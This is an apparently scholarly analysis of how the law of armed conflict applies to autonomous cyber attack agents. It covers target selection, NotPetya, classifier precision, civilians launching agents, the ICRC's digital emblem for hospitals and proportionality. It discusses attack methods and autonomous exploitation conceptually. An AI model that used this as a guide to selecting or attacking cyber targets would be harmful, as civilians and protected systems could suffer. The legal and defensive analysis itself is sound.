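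Whether an attack is lawful therefore depends heavily on what the attacker treats as the "object". The experts noted that if fighters organise through Facebook, an attacker may target only the components of it that the fighters use. They thought the whole internet could become a military objective only in theory. They also discussed a data centre that contains two military servers among many civilian ones. An attacker may not overheat the entire server farm by shutting down its cooling if it could feasibly shut down only the cooling for the clusters that contain the military servers, even if the harm to civilians would not be excessive. The rule comes from Article 51(5)(a), which forbids bombing a whole town as though the separate military objectives in it were one target.

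This rule is stricter for a capable agent than for a crude one. If an agent can find the army's virtual machines inside a cloud region and disable only those, its operators cannot justify disabling the hardware that civilian customers share. The defender also has some influence, because peacetime decisions about where to put data centres may determine how much danger civilians face in war (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026, *Data Centers at War*).

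States and experts also disagree about how close the link to the fighting must be. Most of the experts thought that a civilian email service's computers do not become a military objective when soldiers use the service to write to their families, though a minority argued that these emails sustain the troops' morale. All agreed that the computers qualify if the emails carry militarily useful information. The US Navy's handbook for commanders allows attacks on objects that sustain the enemy's war effort economically, such as an oil export industry that pays for it. Most of the experts rejected this because they considered the connection to military action too remote. Two allies could therefore give their agents different lists of lawful targets in the same war.

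### When the attacker is not sure

Article 52(3) of the Protocol requires an attacker in doubt to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a home or school, is not making an effective contribution to military action. The Tallinn experts could not agree that this presumption is customary law, which would bind states outside the Protocol. Some objected that it shifts the burden of proof from the defender to the attacker. Their compromise, Rule 40, requires only "a careful assessment" before the attacker concludes that the object has a military use. The experts accepted a firmer rule for people, under which an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one.

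Neither rule requires certainty. The United Kingdom reads the presumption about people as applying only when "substantial doubt" remains after the attacker has assessed the available information. For objects, the experts required information reliable enough that a reasonable attacker would not hesitate to strike. In their example, an informant reports that the enemy's armed forces are using a university's computer system. Planners who cannot confirm the report may not attack the system, and lacking the means to confirm it does not excuse an attack.

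An engineer can make this the agent's default, so that it leaves a machine alone unless the evidence of military use passes a threshold. The law gives no figure for that threshold, so the commander has to choose one and be able to defend it.

### Indiscriminate attacks and NotPetya

An attacker can violate distinction without aiming at civilians. Article 51(4) bans attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with weapons or methods that cannot be directed at one, and attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit.

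The Tallinn Manual illustrates the ban on indiscriminate attacks with malware hidden in a picture on a public website that both soldiers and civilians visit. The malware damages the computer of anyone who opens the picture with a vulnerable browser, so the attacker has not directed it at a military objective. In another example, an attacker leaves infected memory sticks at conferences, hoping somebody will carry one onto a military base. This is indiscriminate if the malware will probably disable civilian systems along the way, although installing the same malware directly on the base could be lawful. Lawyers therefore cannot approve a piece of code without knowing how its users will deliver it.

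Malware that spreads by itself is particularly hard to keep within these limits. On 27 June 2017, three years into Ukraine's fight against Russian-backed forces, attackers released the NotPetya malware through a corrupted update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It copied itself from machine to machine using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows, and scrambled data so that the owners could not recover it. It soon spread far outside Ukraine, to victims including the Danish shipping group Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and hospitals in Pennsylvania. Maersk put its losses at up to 300 million dollars, and its chairman said it had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. In February 2018, the White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas. When US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in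 2020, they said that three victims alone had lost nearly one billion dollars.

Whether NotPetya was an "attack" depends partly on whether having to reinstall a computer counts as damage, a question on which the Tallinn experts disagreed. If it was an attack, it is hard to justify. Four years earlier, the experts had considered almost the same case, malware that can target a particular military network but will then inevitably spread into civilian networks and cause harm the attacker cannot control. Such malware is unlawful in itself, whatever its first target. NotPetya began in tax software used by ordinary companies, not in a military network.

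Malware is not unlawful merely because it spreads. The experts accepted malware like Stuxnet, which may infect many civilian computers but damages only specific enemy equipment. NotPetya damaged the machines it could get into, and whether a machine is vulnerable has little to do with whether it is military. Its makers had no practical way to recall it. A learning agent could in principle do better, because it can examine each machine before damaging it. How much this helps depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how many of the machines it reaches are civilian.

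### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

Suppose an agent can reach 10,000 machines, of which 200 are military. Its classifier, the component that sorts machines into military and civilian, finds 95 percent of the military machines and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 190 military machines and 196 civilian ones, so just over half of the machines on its target list are civilian despite the classifier's low error rates.

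Statisticians call the share of flagged machines that really are military the classifier's precision:

precision = 190 / (190 + 196) ≈ 49 percent

The precision is low because of the base rate, which is the share of reachable machines that are military. There are 49 civilian machines for every military one, so a small error rate among the civilian machines produces as many flags as a high success rate among the military ones. Finding more of the military machines would barely help, since precision would be only about 51 percent even if the classifier found all 200. To reach 95 percent, the classifier could wrongly flag only about ten civilian machines, which means cutting its false-positive rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

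Better intelligence can achieve the same result without a better classifier. Suppose analysts study the network first and give the agent a list of 400 machines, 180 of which are military. The table compares the three cases.

| Illustrative case | Military machines flagged | Civilian machines flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machines, 2% false positives | 190 | 196 | 49% |
| 10,000 machines, 0.1% false positives | 190 | 10 | 95% |
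| 400 machines chosen by analysts, 2% false positives | 171 | 4 | 97% |

The analysts' list is more precise but leaves out 20 military machines. The gain in precision would probably also be smaller than the table suggests, because civilian machines that look military to an analyst may look military to the classifier too. Its error rate on the shorter list could therefore exceed 2 percent. A second, separate check on each flagged machine helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but two checks that both rely on network traffic will often fail on the same machines.

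In the original case, a flagged machine is about as likely to be civilian as military. No reasonable commander could attack it on the flag alone, and if it normally serves civilians, the presumption of civilian use would forbid the attack. The classifier is still useful for investigation, because it narrows 10,000 machines to 386 for people or further tests to examine. The legal problem arises when the flag itself triggers the attack. Even a precision of 95 percent would not automatically make the attack lawful, because the law sets no such threshold and one of the ten civilian machines still flagged might control a ventilator.

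### Are unpredictable agents indiscriminate in themselves?

Nobody can predict everything a learning system will do, and critics conclude that some of these systems are unlawful however carefully an armed force uses them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025, makes this argument mainly about physical weapons. The ICRC argues that a user who cannot understand, predict or explain what a system will do cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects, so using it amounts to "blind firing". It is most concerned about systems that continue to learn after launch, since they may apply force in ways the user did not foresee.

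The ICRC wants a new treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as warships. An object that is military only by use can become civilian again between launch and strike. If states applied this limit to cyber agents, an agent could attack a military command server, but not a router, laptop or cloud region that is military only by use.

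The opposing view is that using a system known to misidentify some people does not necessarily violate distinction, because the law regulates how people use a weapon, not the technology in it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives the example of an enemy command centre with five to ten civilian workers inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers, but would also shoot three to five of the civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. The article argues that the attacker directs both weapons at the same lawful target, and that the law permits incidental deaths, even expected ones, if they are not excessive. It adds that the attacker would have to choose the drone, because it kills fewer civilians.

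The article is right that existing law contains no general ban on imprecise weapons. The Tallinn experts agreed and regarded only "shots in the dark" as indiscriminate by nature. They struggled to find a cyber weapon that would always be indiscriminate, since even malware that cannot tell one target from another may be lawful inside a closed military network.

But the command centre is a poor model for most cyber operations. The drone's mistakes happen inside a building that is itself a military objective. An agent searching 10,000 mostly civilian machines is not confined to a military objective in this way, and its operators are not allowed to treat the whole network as one target. Each civilian machine it wipes by mistake is a separate object that it selected and attacked. If the operators know in advance that half the machines it selects will be civilian, it is hard to maintain that they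 are directing the attack at military objectives.

The two positions partly overlap. The article accepts that the less predictable a system is, the fewer situations commanders may use it in, and the ICRC accepts that autonomous weapons can be lawful under strict limits. They differ on whether some learning systems are too unpredictable to use in any situation. The example of the closed military network suggests that a lawful use will usually exist, but only if the agent cannot leave that network.

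### When civilians lose their protection

Attackers may target members of the enemy's armed forces at almost any time because of their status. The main exceptions are medical and religious personnel and anyone who has surrendered, been captured or been incapacitated by wounds or sickness. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. During that time, the enemy may attack them with any lawful weapon, including a missile, and does not have to count harm to them in the proportionality assessment.

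The treaties do not define direct participation. In 2009 the ICRC published non-binding guidance with a three-part test, which the Tallinn experts generally accepted. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) lists the three conditions, all of which an act must meet. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that are protected from attack (the threshold of harm). There must be a direct causal link between the act and the harm (direct causation). And the person must intend the act to support one party to the conflict at another's expense (belligerent nexus). The student with the hijacked laptop therefore remains protected, because a person who does not know about an attack is not acting in support of either side.

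Direct causation normally means that the act brings about the harm "in one causal step". An act that would not cause the harm on its own can still count as direct participation if it is an integral part of a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that does. In a drone strike, this covers the person who marks the target and the radio operator as well as the person who fires. It does not cover people who only build up a party's capacity to fight, for example by financing the war or designing weapons, even if the war would be impossible without them. A civilian who assembles a roadside bomb is not participating directly, but one who plants it is.

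### The IT Army and the volunteer who walks away

Civilians have joined cyber operations on a large scale in Ukraine. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov called for volunteers to join what became the IT Army of Ukraine. Its Telegram channel had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Administrators posted targets two or three times a week, and volunteers used shared tools to flood them with traffic. The targets included banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services. A separate in-house team probably had links to Ukraine's defence and intelligence services.

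Subscribing to a channel harms nobody and is not direct participation. A volunteer who floods a Russian army system with traffic does participate directly, and the Tallinn experts considered this an unambiguous example. But a volunteer who makes an online pharmacy unavailable for an afternoon probably does not reach the threshold of harm, because the outage does not weaken the Russian armed forces, kill or injure anyone, or destroy anything. A volunteer who disrupts only civilian services in this way keeps full protection from attack, although a court may still convict that person of a crime. The in-house team has less protection. If it is an organised armed group, some of the experts would allow Russia to target its members at any time because they belong to it. Others would limit this to members with a continuous combat role.

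Saito and colleagues use three scenarios to examine what changes when such volunteers use AI. In the simplest, an IT Army volunteer asks a commercial language model to draft a script for flooding a Russian military system, then edits and runs it. The volunteer chooses the target and starts the attack, so the causal link is as direct as it would be without the model.

The next scenario draws on an experiment in which an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 with 91 lines of code exploited 87 percent of a set of known software flaws after reading their descriptions. A hacktivist gives a similar agent a target and approves each step before it acts. The agent may suggest steps that the hacktivist would not have thought of, but a person still authorises the one that causes the harm. Saito and colleagues conclude that this too is direct participation. They add that human approval will be a weaker safeguard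 as agents get better at framing the options.

In the last scenario, the hacktivist tells a group of cooperating agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a company that handles logistics for the Russian military. The hacktivist launches them and leaves. Over the following hours or days, the agents choose the machines, write the attack code, adapt to the defences and disrupt the network.

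Saito and colleagues argue that the ICRC's test fails here. Many steps lie between the launch and the harm, so the launch does not cause the harm in a single step. It is not an integral part of a team's operation either, because no other person takes part and nobody has yet planned a concrete operation. The hacktivist would therefore count as merely building capacity, like a weapons designer, and would keep full protection from attack. They think this is contrary to the rule's purpose, because the hacktivist has deliberately sent a weapon against a military target.

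Saito and colleagues argue that the agents differ from mines because the agents work out for themselves what to attack and how. This is their reply to the objection that the guidance already covers weapons that act long after a person has left. Under the guidance, mines, booby traps, timer-controlled devices and computer network attacks can all satisfy direct causation. A person who lays a mine does not know who will step on it or when, but has fixed its rule for exploding in advance. Saito and colleagues make the same distinction for worms, which follow instructions written before release.

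This difference is real, but it does not seem to support their conclusion. In the guidance's examples of capacity-building, such as financing and weapons production, somebody else decides whether to attack. Nobody else makes that decision in the last scenario. The hacktivist has chosen an enemy organisation, intended the harm and released the means of causing it, which is closer to planting a bomb than to assembling its parts. This reading is supported by the ICRC's own position on autonomous weapons, which is that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and that the attack begins when that person activates it. If a soldier who activates an autonomous weapon is already attacking, it would be strange to treat a civilian who activates one as merely a supplier.

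The argument is stronger when the instructions are vague. An instruction such as "disable this fuel controller" specifies an attack, while "do whatever helps our side" specifies almost nothing. Saito and colleagues use the term "goal-specification granularity" for how much of an agent's behavior a person fixes at launch. When the person fixes very little, it becomes difficult to connect the launch to the particular harm that follows.

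They are also right that timing is a problem, though mines raise it too. A civilian loses protection only "for such time" as the participation lasts. The Tallinn experts considered a logic bomb, which is code that lies dormant until something triggers it. Most of them thought that a person who plants one and later triggers it is participating from the planning stage until the trigger. If somebody else triggers it, the person who planted it stops participating when they give up an active role. By the same reasoning, the hacktivist regains protection soon after walking away, even if the agents continue for days. The enemy may attack the servers the agents run on, if these qualify as military objectives, but usually not the person who started the agents.

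The answer is less clear for someone who launches agents repeatedly. The experts imagined a hacktivist who carries out seven cyber attacks in a month. Some, following the ICRC, thought the hacktivist loses protection only during each one. Others thought this creates a "revolving door" and would allow an attack on the hacktivist at any time during the month.

### Employees of AI suppliers

On 31 March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and the data analysis firm Palantir, "legitimate targets" and told their employees to evacuate. The law does not allow an attacker to target a company's whole staff. Employees are normally civilians, so an attacker has to apply the three-part test to each person. The most important exception is a company that an army hires to carry out cyber attacks. Most of the Tallinn experts would treat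 such a company as an organised armed group belonging to the army's side, while a minority thought that a contract alone is not enough to make it one.

In *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon considers which Palantir employees could be legitimate targets. The company's software has reportedly helped the US armed forces identify targets in Iran. Kalyon concludes that most employees remain protected from attack, including human resources staff and engineers who work on general AI infrastructure. But an engineer who helps operate the targeting software during the campaign may be participating directly in hostilities, even without knowing which strikes will follow.

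Kalyon's conclusion about that engineer stretches the ICRC's wording, since a campaign lasting weeks is not obviously a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation". Schmitt would go further and judge people by how critical their work is to the use of violence against the enemy. Kalyon persuasively objects that almost any specialist at an important supplier could then become a target. The ICRC's guidance excludes people whose work is indispensable but only indirectly connected to the harm, and Opinio Juris' *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* (2026) notes that suppliers mostly influence the fighting indirectly, through their choices about data, software and interfaces.

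Autonomous agents may bring more company employees close to direct participation in hostilities. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that many military AI products will need constant monitoring, updating and refinement by their suppliers during use. The Tallinn experts counted designing malware for a specific target's weaknesses as direct participation, so an engineer who adjusts an agent to exploit a weakness in one particular enemy network is participating directly, while someone who publishes a hacking tool for anyone to download is not. The experts could not agree about a person who supplies malware knowing that the recipient will attack with it, but not knowing the target. Engineers are in much the same position if their company provides an agent to an armed force and leaves the choice of targets to the force's officers or to the agent itself.

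## Marking protected systems so that software can recognise them

An agent that infers a server's purpose from its traffic and file names will sometimes mistake a hospital's server for an army's. To make that guess unnecessary for medical and humanitarian systems, the ICRC is developing a digital emblem. Like a red cross on a hospital roof, the emblem would show that a digital asset has special protection under the law of armed conflict, but in a form that software can read and authenticate.

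A machine-readable emblem lets software replace part of a hard judgement with a lookup. An agent may misread the evidence about whether a server contributes effectively to military action, but any program can follow a fixed procedure to check for a valid emblem. An engineer can also run the check in a separate program that blocks the agent's access to marked systems, so that their safety does not depend on the agent's judgement. Microsoft argues in *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* (2026) that machine-readable signals matter more as cyber operations become more automated.

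### Who has special protection

The duty to respect and protect medical services goes further than the ban on attacking them. *IHL's lighthouse*, by ICRC advisers D'Cunha and Vignati, says that deleting or encrypting patient data, disrupting medical equipment and breaking into the ICRC's databases all violate the law. Special protection covers civilian and military medical services that work exclusively for medical purposes. It also covers the ICRC, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and some activities of the national societies.

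An army's field hospital has special protection although it belongs to the army. An agent that sorts machines into military and civilian would miss this protection, because even a perfectly accurate classifier would put the hospital's server on the military list. An emblem marking the server as protected would correct that error.

A hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it to harm the enemy, for example by directing attacks from its computers. Even then, the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I normally require the enemy to warn first and allow reasonable time for the misuse to stop. An agent that detects hostile traffic from a hospital therefore may not simply disable its network.

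### How the Authentic Digital Emblem works

After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC chose to focus on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), according to its project page, *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. The lead designer is Felix Linker, a security researcher at ETH Zurich. His *ADEM Core Specification* (2026) sets out the roles of the organisation that issues an emblem, the authority that vouches for the issuer, and the "validator" that checks the emblem.

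Suppose a hospital in state B wants to mark its patient records server. It first creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key. The hospital ties its main public key to its web address through a certificate, which goes into public logs. It therefore cannot later deny having used that key, or present different keys to different people.

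Next, an authority such as B's health ministry signs an endorsement confirming that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital is entitled to issue emblems. The ministry can restrict the endorsement to certain addresses and limit how long each emblem lasts.

The hospital then signs the emblem, a short statement that lists the protected systems and gives a start and end date. Linker's sample emblem is valid for about 31 days. The hospital can identify a system by its domain name or IP address. It may list only systems used solely for protected purposes, so it can mark its own virtual machine in the cloud, but not the underlying physical server if other customers share it.

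The hospital publishes the emblem through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for translating names into IP addresses. The directory can also hold short texts, called TXT records. A companion draft, *ADEM* (Linker, 2026), proposes putting the emblem and each endorsement in its own TXT record, with a label beginning with "adem". Before acting against the server, an agent requests and checks these records. The table groups the possible results.

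| Result | What the agent has established |
|---|---|
| Unsigned | The emblem has no signature |
| Invalid | A signature is false, an endorsement has expired or is missing from the chain, or the emblem exceeds the limits in an endorsement |
| Signed | The signatures are correct, but do not show which organisation made them |
| Organisational | The key belongs to the organisation that the emblem names |
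| Endorsed | Another organisation also vouches for the issuer |

A signed, organisational or endorsed emblem is "trusted" if the validator already trusts one of the keys involved, and "untrusted" otherwise. This makes eight possible results in all.

Choosing which keys to trust is difficult in war because an army most needs to recognise the enemy's hospitals, whose endorsements will usually come from the enemy's government. Linker leaves the choice to validators and mentions that military units could use the keys of their own state or its allies. An agent that trusts only those keys would rate most enemy hospitals as untrusted. Several authorities can endorse the same hospital, so an endorsement from an organisation that both sides trust would help.

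Under Linker's specification, any emblem that is not invalid signals protection, but he strongly advises validators to confirm an unknown key by some other route before accepting an emblem that rests only on it. When an agent encounters such an emblem, the sensible default is to stop and refer the case to a person. The same applies to an invalid emblem, since a hospital does not lose its protection by forgetting to renew its emblem.

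### A sign that attackers have to trust

Unlike most security systems, which serve authorised users, the digital emblem has to be usable by attackers, as Swiss Cyber Storm's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) explains. Nothing technical forces attackers to look for the emblem, and they will not look if doing so endangers their operation.

The designers require covert inspection, which means that nobody can tell when an attacker checks for an emblem. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) explains that if defenders could detect the checks, the emblem would alert them to a possible attack, so attackers would avoid checking for it. DNS helps to hide the checks because computers constantly request TXT records for other reasons, such as confirming that an email is genuine. But an agent that looked up thousands of names in a few minutes might still stand out.

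Keeping emblem checks secret limits what a hospital can prove after an attack. It may be able to prove that its emblem was available at the time, but not that the attacker read it, because a system that recorded the check would also reveal it. Only the attacker can show that it checked the emblem and what the result was.

The emblem must also be decentralised, so that no international body controls who displays it. Each party to a conflict already authorises its own medical services to display the physical red cross. A central registry could delay or refuse an emblem, and an intruder who took it over could discredit every emblem. Decentralisation limits that damage, but an individual hospital's key can still be stolen, so Fainchtein and colleagues require a remedy such as revoking keys or making them expire quickly.

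A hospital must be able to remove its emblem when displaying it is too risky, for example when an enemy is hunting for medical systems. Letting the emblem expire is not enough, because an attacker could still find it and learn that the server is medical. Someone might also republish a copy of an emblem that the hospital has withdrawn, though its expiry date limits how long the copy stays valid.

### Labels, marked addresses and oblivious tokens

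The ICRC considered two simpler designs in *Towards a 'digital emblem'* (2022). One would add a special label to a protected system's domain name. Both people and programs could read it, but somebody would have to decide who may register such names, which is hard to reconcile with decentralisation. The other would build the sign into IP addresses. It could identify protected messages in transit as well as the computers at either end, but a hospital that wanted to hide its status would presumably have to change its address.

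A label or marked address alone does not prove that its user is entitled to it. ADEM's signatures provide that proof, but they cannot stop a dishonest defender from misusing a genuine emblem. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) points out that the defender can give a military server the address listed in a hospital's emblem. The defender can also route that server's traffic through a marked hospital computer, so that an outsider sees only the hospital.

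Their own design is meant to withstand cheating by either side. The defender may try to extend the hospital's protection to military machines or to detect the attacker's checks, and the attacker may use the checks to learn about the hospital's software. The design relies on a secure area of the processor that works in a way the computer's administrator cannot alter. A neutral organisation such as the ICRC sets up this area on each protected device.

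The attacker first breaks into a computer and plants a small program, which opens an ordinary encrypted connection to the attacker's server. On a protected device, the secure area adds a token to every outgoing connection, including this one. The token depends on the memory of the program that opened the connection. The attacker's server tests whether the token matches the planted program. If it does, the program and the secure area are on the same machine, so the attacker has reached a protected device and not a military computer placed behind one. The exchange looks like normal encrypted traffic, and the attacker learns nothing about the device except whether the token matches.

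In a prototype, generating the token added about 144 milliseconds to each new connection, which most users would hardly notice. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secret keys from such secure areas. This is a more serious weakness, because a defender with the key could copy the emblem to other machines. A failed check also proves little, because somebody may have tampered with the token.

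Checking for an oblivious token raises a legal difficulty because the attacker has to break into a computer to find out whether it is protected. If it belongs to a hospital, the intrusion may already have interfered with medical work. Liskij and colleagues reply in effect that sophisticated attackers operate this way anyway, and that no check from outside can defeat a defender who controls the whole network. An agent could use both designs, looking for an ADEM emblem before entering a system and for an oblivious token before damaging anything inside it.

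### From prototype to treaty

States gave the digital emblem project political support on 31 October 2024 at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent in Geneva, which brings together the parties to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross movement. They adopted a resolution by consensus that encourages the ICRC to continue consulting on the emblem. The resolution also calls on parties to conflicts to respect and protect medical personnel and units, including in their use of information technology. It does not adopt the emblem or oblige anyone to recognise it.

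Digital emblems also need technical standards, which a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body that develops internet standards, began developing in July 2025. Its charter, on the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page, requires it to complete a list of requirements, then an architecture, and then a protocol for finding and checking emblems through DNS. The group had planned a final round of comments on the requirements for November 2025, but the IETF posted another draft of them on 6 July 2026.

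The charter currently requires an emblem to identify a system by its domain name. This limits agents, because many machines inside a hospital's network, such as infusion pumps, may have no public name to look up. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that emblems for armed conflict would benefit from other ways of finding them.

ADEM had its first military test at Crossed Swords, a cyber exercise that the CCDCOE opened in Tallinn on 25 November 2025. Neither Liivoja's account for the Lieber Institute nor Swiss Cyber Storm's reports any findings. The accounts therefore show that a military exercise could include the prototype, but not whether attackers found the emblems reliably or changed their plans because of them.

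The ICRC launched the project's second phase on 9 July 2026 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026), several national Red Cross societies had already tried the prototype, and further testing will take several years. The ICRC also presented the project at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, on 2 November, as it reported in *The Digital Emblem* (2026). Presenting it outside the West matters because the emblem would be of limited use if only Western armed forces recognised it.

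States must also write the emblem into the law. They could amend Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which already regulates signals such as the flashing blue light on medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Liivoja is somewhat hopeful because the change would be technical and the Protocol has a simplified procedure for amending the annex. In 2005 states agreed on a new physical emblem, the red crystal, despite political sensitivities.

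### Would an emblem make hospitals safer?

The most worrying objection is that emblems would give attackers a list of poorly defended targets. Humanitarian organisations often lack money for cyber defence. Stéphane Duguin, who heads the Protect.ngo foundation in Geneva, told Swissinfo that they are easy targets both for criminals seeking ransoms and for states that dislike their work. An agent could search millions of domain names for emblems with very little effort.

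Laurent Gisel of the ICRC says that when states adopted the red cross in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would draw more fire, but the opposite happened. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since those ambulances faced armies, not ransomware gangs on another continent. Marking has also failed against armies. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes beacons that autonomous physical weapons could recognise. It cites attacks on medical facilities in Kunduz in 2015 and al-Atareb in 2021, even though the attackers had received GPS data for protected sites.

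Attackers already find humanitarian and medical organisations without emblems. Intruders reached the personal data of more than 515,000 people on ICRC servers in 2022, and in May 2026 a breach at the World Food Programme exposed data on 600,000 households in Gaza. A hospital's website usually identifies it as a hospital. An emblem would therefore add the most risk for systems whose names don't reveal their purpose, and their owners can choose not to display it. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how many attackers would respect the emblem, which nobody has yet measured.

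Fake emblems are a smaller problem than they first appear. An outsider cannot forge a ministry's signature without stealing its key, and the public logs leave evidence against an organisation that misuses its own key. Hiding a military server behind a real hospital's emblem is harder to prevent, but armies can misuse painted red crosses in the same way. Gisel notes that once the digital emblem is part of the law, states will have to suppress its misuse as they do with the physical emblems. Attackers have less reason to trust the digital emblem until then.

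The objection that the emblem covers too little is harder to answer. Liivoja stresses that some medical facilities and humanitarian organisations are not covered by the legal protection for medical services, so they could not use the emblem. Many medical charities prefer their own logos even where they could use the red cross. The power station and water supply that a hospital depends on would not qualify either. Other emblems could eventually cover cultural property, civil defence, and dams and nuclear power stations, but most civilian systems would still have no emblem. Duguin adds that nobody yet knows what the digital emblem will cost, and that some organisations may not be able to afford it.

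### Why an unmarked system is not a lawful target

Emblems show that something is protected, but the protection does not depend on them. An attacker who knows that a building is a hospital must spare it, even if it has no red cross on its roof. The same holds for a server whose owner has not adopted the digital emblem, has removed it for safety, or has a faulty DNS record. Other civilian systems have never needed a sign, because an attacker may strike only military objectives.

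Suppose an agent can reach 1,000 machines, of which 20 are military and 980 civilian. The civilian machines include 50 in hospitals, 30 of them with emblems. The lookup rules out those 30, leaving 970 machines, of which 950 are civilian. That is about 98 percent, almost the same share as before. The lookup protects 30 hospital machines but does almost nothing to help the agent find the military ones.

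Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target does not have special protection, and once emblems are in use, it will be hard to argue that a quick automated check for one was not feasible. But if the agent finds no emblem, its operators still need evidence that the system is a military objective. If developers penalise a learning agent only for damaging marked systems, it may learn to treat all others as permitted targets, so they should also train and test it on unmarked hospital systems.

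## Proportionality: weighing civilian harm against military advantage

An agent that attacks no hospital computers could still cause patients to die, for example by disabling an army's server that shares a physical machine with an ambulance dispatch system. The proportionality rule governs this kind of harm to civilians from attacks on lawful targets.

### The wording of Article 51(5)(b)

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack "which may be expected to cause" incidental civilian death, injury or damage that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

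"Expected" and "anticipated" refer to a forecast. Schmitt explains in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* that the outcome matters only as evidence of what the attackers believed, or should have believed, beforehand. In *Galić*, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Lawyers usually call this person the reasonable commander. A commander who sincerely trusts an agent's forecast can therefore break the rule if a reasonable commander would have known that the agent underestimates harm.

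Commanders must also actively seek whatever relevant information is reasonably available. No expert at a 2016 ICRC meeting contested this, though some were reluctant to say that armed forces must employ engineers or other specialists for this purpose.

In *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of "Incidental" Civilian Harm* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Aurel Sari argues that civilian harm is "incidental" when it is an unwanted consequence of an attack on a military objective. Sari is answering scholars who think harm is incidental only if it is numerically the lesser effect of the attack. On their view, firing a rocket-propelled grenade at one armoured vehicle would be indiscriminate if the blast was likely to break some nearby windows. Suppose an army rents one virtual machine on a computer that also serves forty civilian customers. On the view Sari rejects, disabling the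 whole computer is unlawful from the start. On Sari's view, which fits military practice better, the attacker has to weigh the harm to the customers against the military advantage, so their protection depends much more on how well the attacker does this.

CCDCOE's *Proportionality* defines a "concrete and direct" advantage as one that is "substantial and relatively close". Attackers must disregard gains that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the long term. The article does not apply the same limit to civilian harm, so a distant harm can count even though an equally distant advantage would not.

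Nobody has managed to define "excessive", and Wright concluded in 2012, after reviewing court decisions, commentaries and scholarship, that it cannot be done. Schmitt describes it as a significant imbalance between civilian harm and military advantage, so an attack that kills six combatants and seven civilians is not automatically unlawful. Killing the commander of a major unit might justify considerable civilian harm, while killing a few soldiers far from the front might not justify a single civilian death. Schmitt also rejects a suggestion in the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol that extensive harm is always excessive. *Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance Towards Humanity* (Boogaard, 2019) proposes adding the attack's probability of success to the assessment. An agent that often fails to disable its target would then offer less advantage for the same risk to civilians.

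### What counts as harm in a network

The Tallinn experts agreed that attackers must count indirect harm if they should expect it, as well as damage to civilian systems that the malicious code passes through on its way to the target. They gave the example of an attack on the Global Positioning System, which is a lawful target because armed forces use it. Merchant ships and civil aircraft use it too, so the attacker has to count the accidents that may follow. The experts also agreed that inconvenience, irritation, stress and fear do not count.

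They accepted that loss of function can sometimes be "damage", but this brings back their disagreement about what makes a cyber operation an attack. If an object is damaged only when it needs new parts, an attacker weighing civilian harm can ignore a civilian server whose owner has to reinstall its software. An officer's definition of "attack" therefore also determines much of what counts as civilian harm.

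There has to be a limit to which indirect harms count. Gillard (2018) makes causation and foreseeability a key step in the assessment. One of the ICRC's experts described a chain of events that was too long: sinking a ship in the Strait of Hormuz raises the price of oil, poor oil-importing countries cut their bread subsidies, and more people die of malnutrition. Another expert would have counted only harm that the attack causes in a single step. Several replied, in a reading closer to the treaty's text, that the treaty contains no such limit and that a commander who expects harm must count it even if it will occur much later.

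The experts applied these ideas to a hypothetical power station that supplies an enemy command post, civilian homes and hospitals. Bombing the command post would be disproportionate, so the attacker considers destroying the power station instead. The experts generally agreed that the attacker must count damage to the surrounding buildings, and the effects on hospitals and drinking water if these could lead to injury or death. They disagreed about whether to count the loss of heating, and one expert dismissed the loss of air conditioning and social media. An agent that shut the station down through its control software would spare the surrounding buildings, but the hospitals and waterworks would still lose power.

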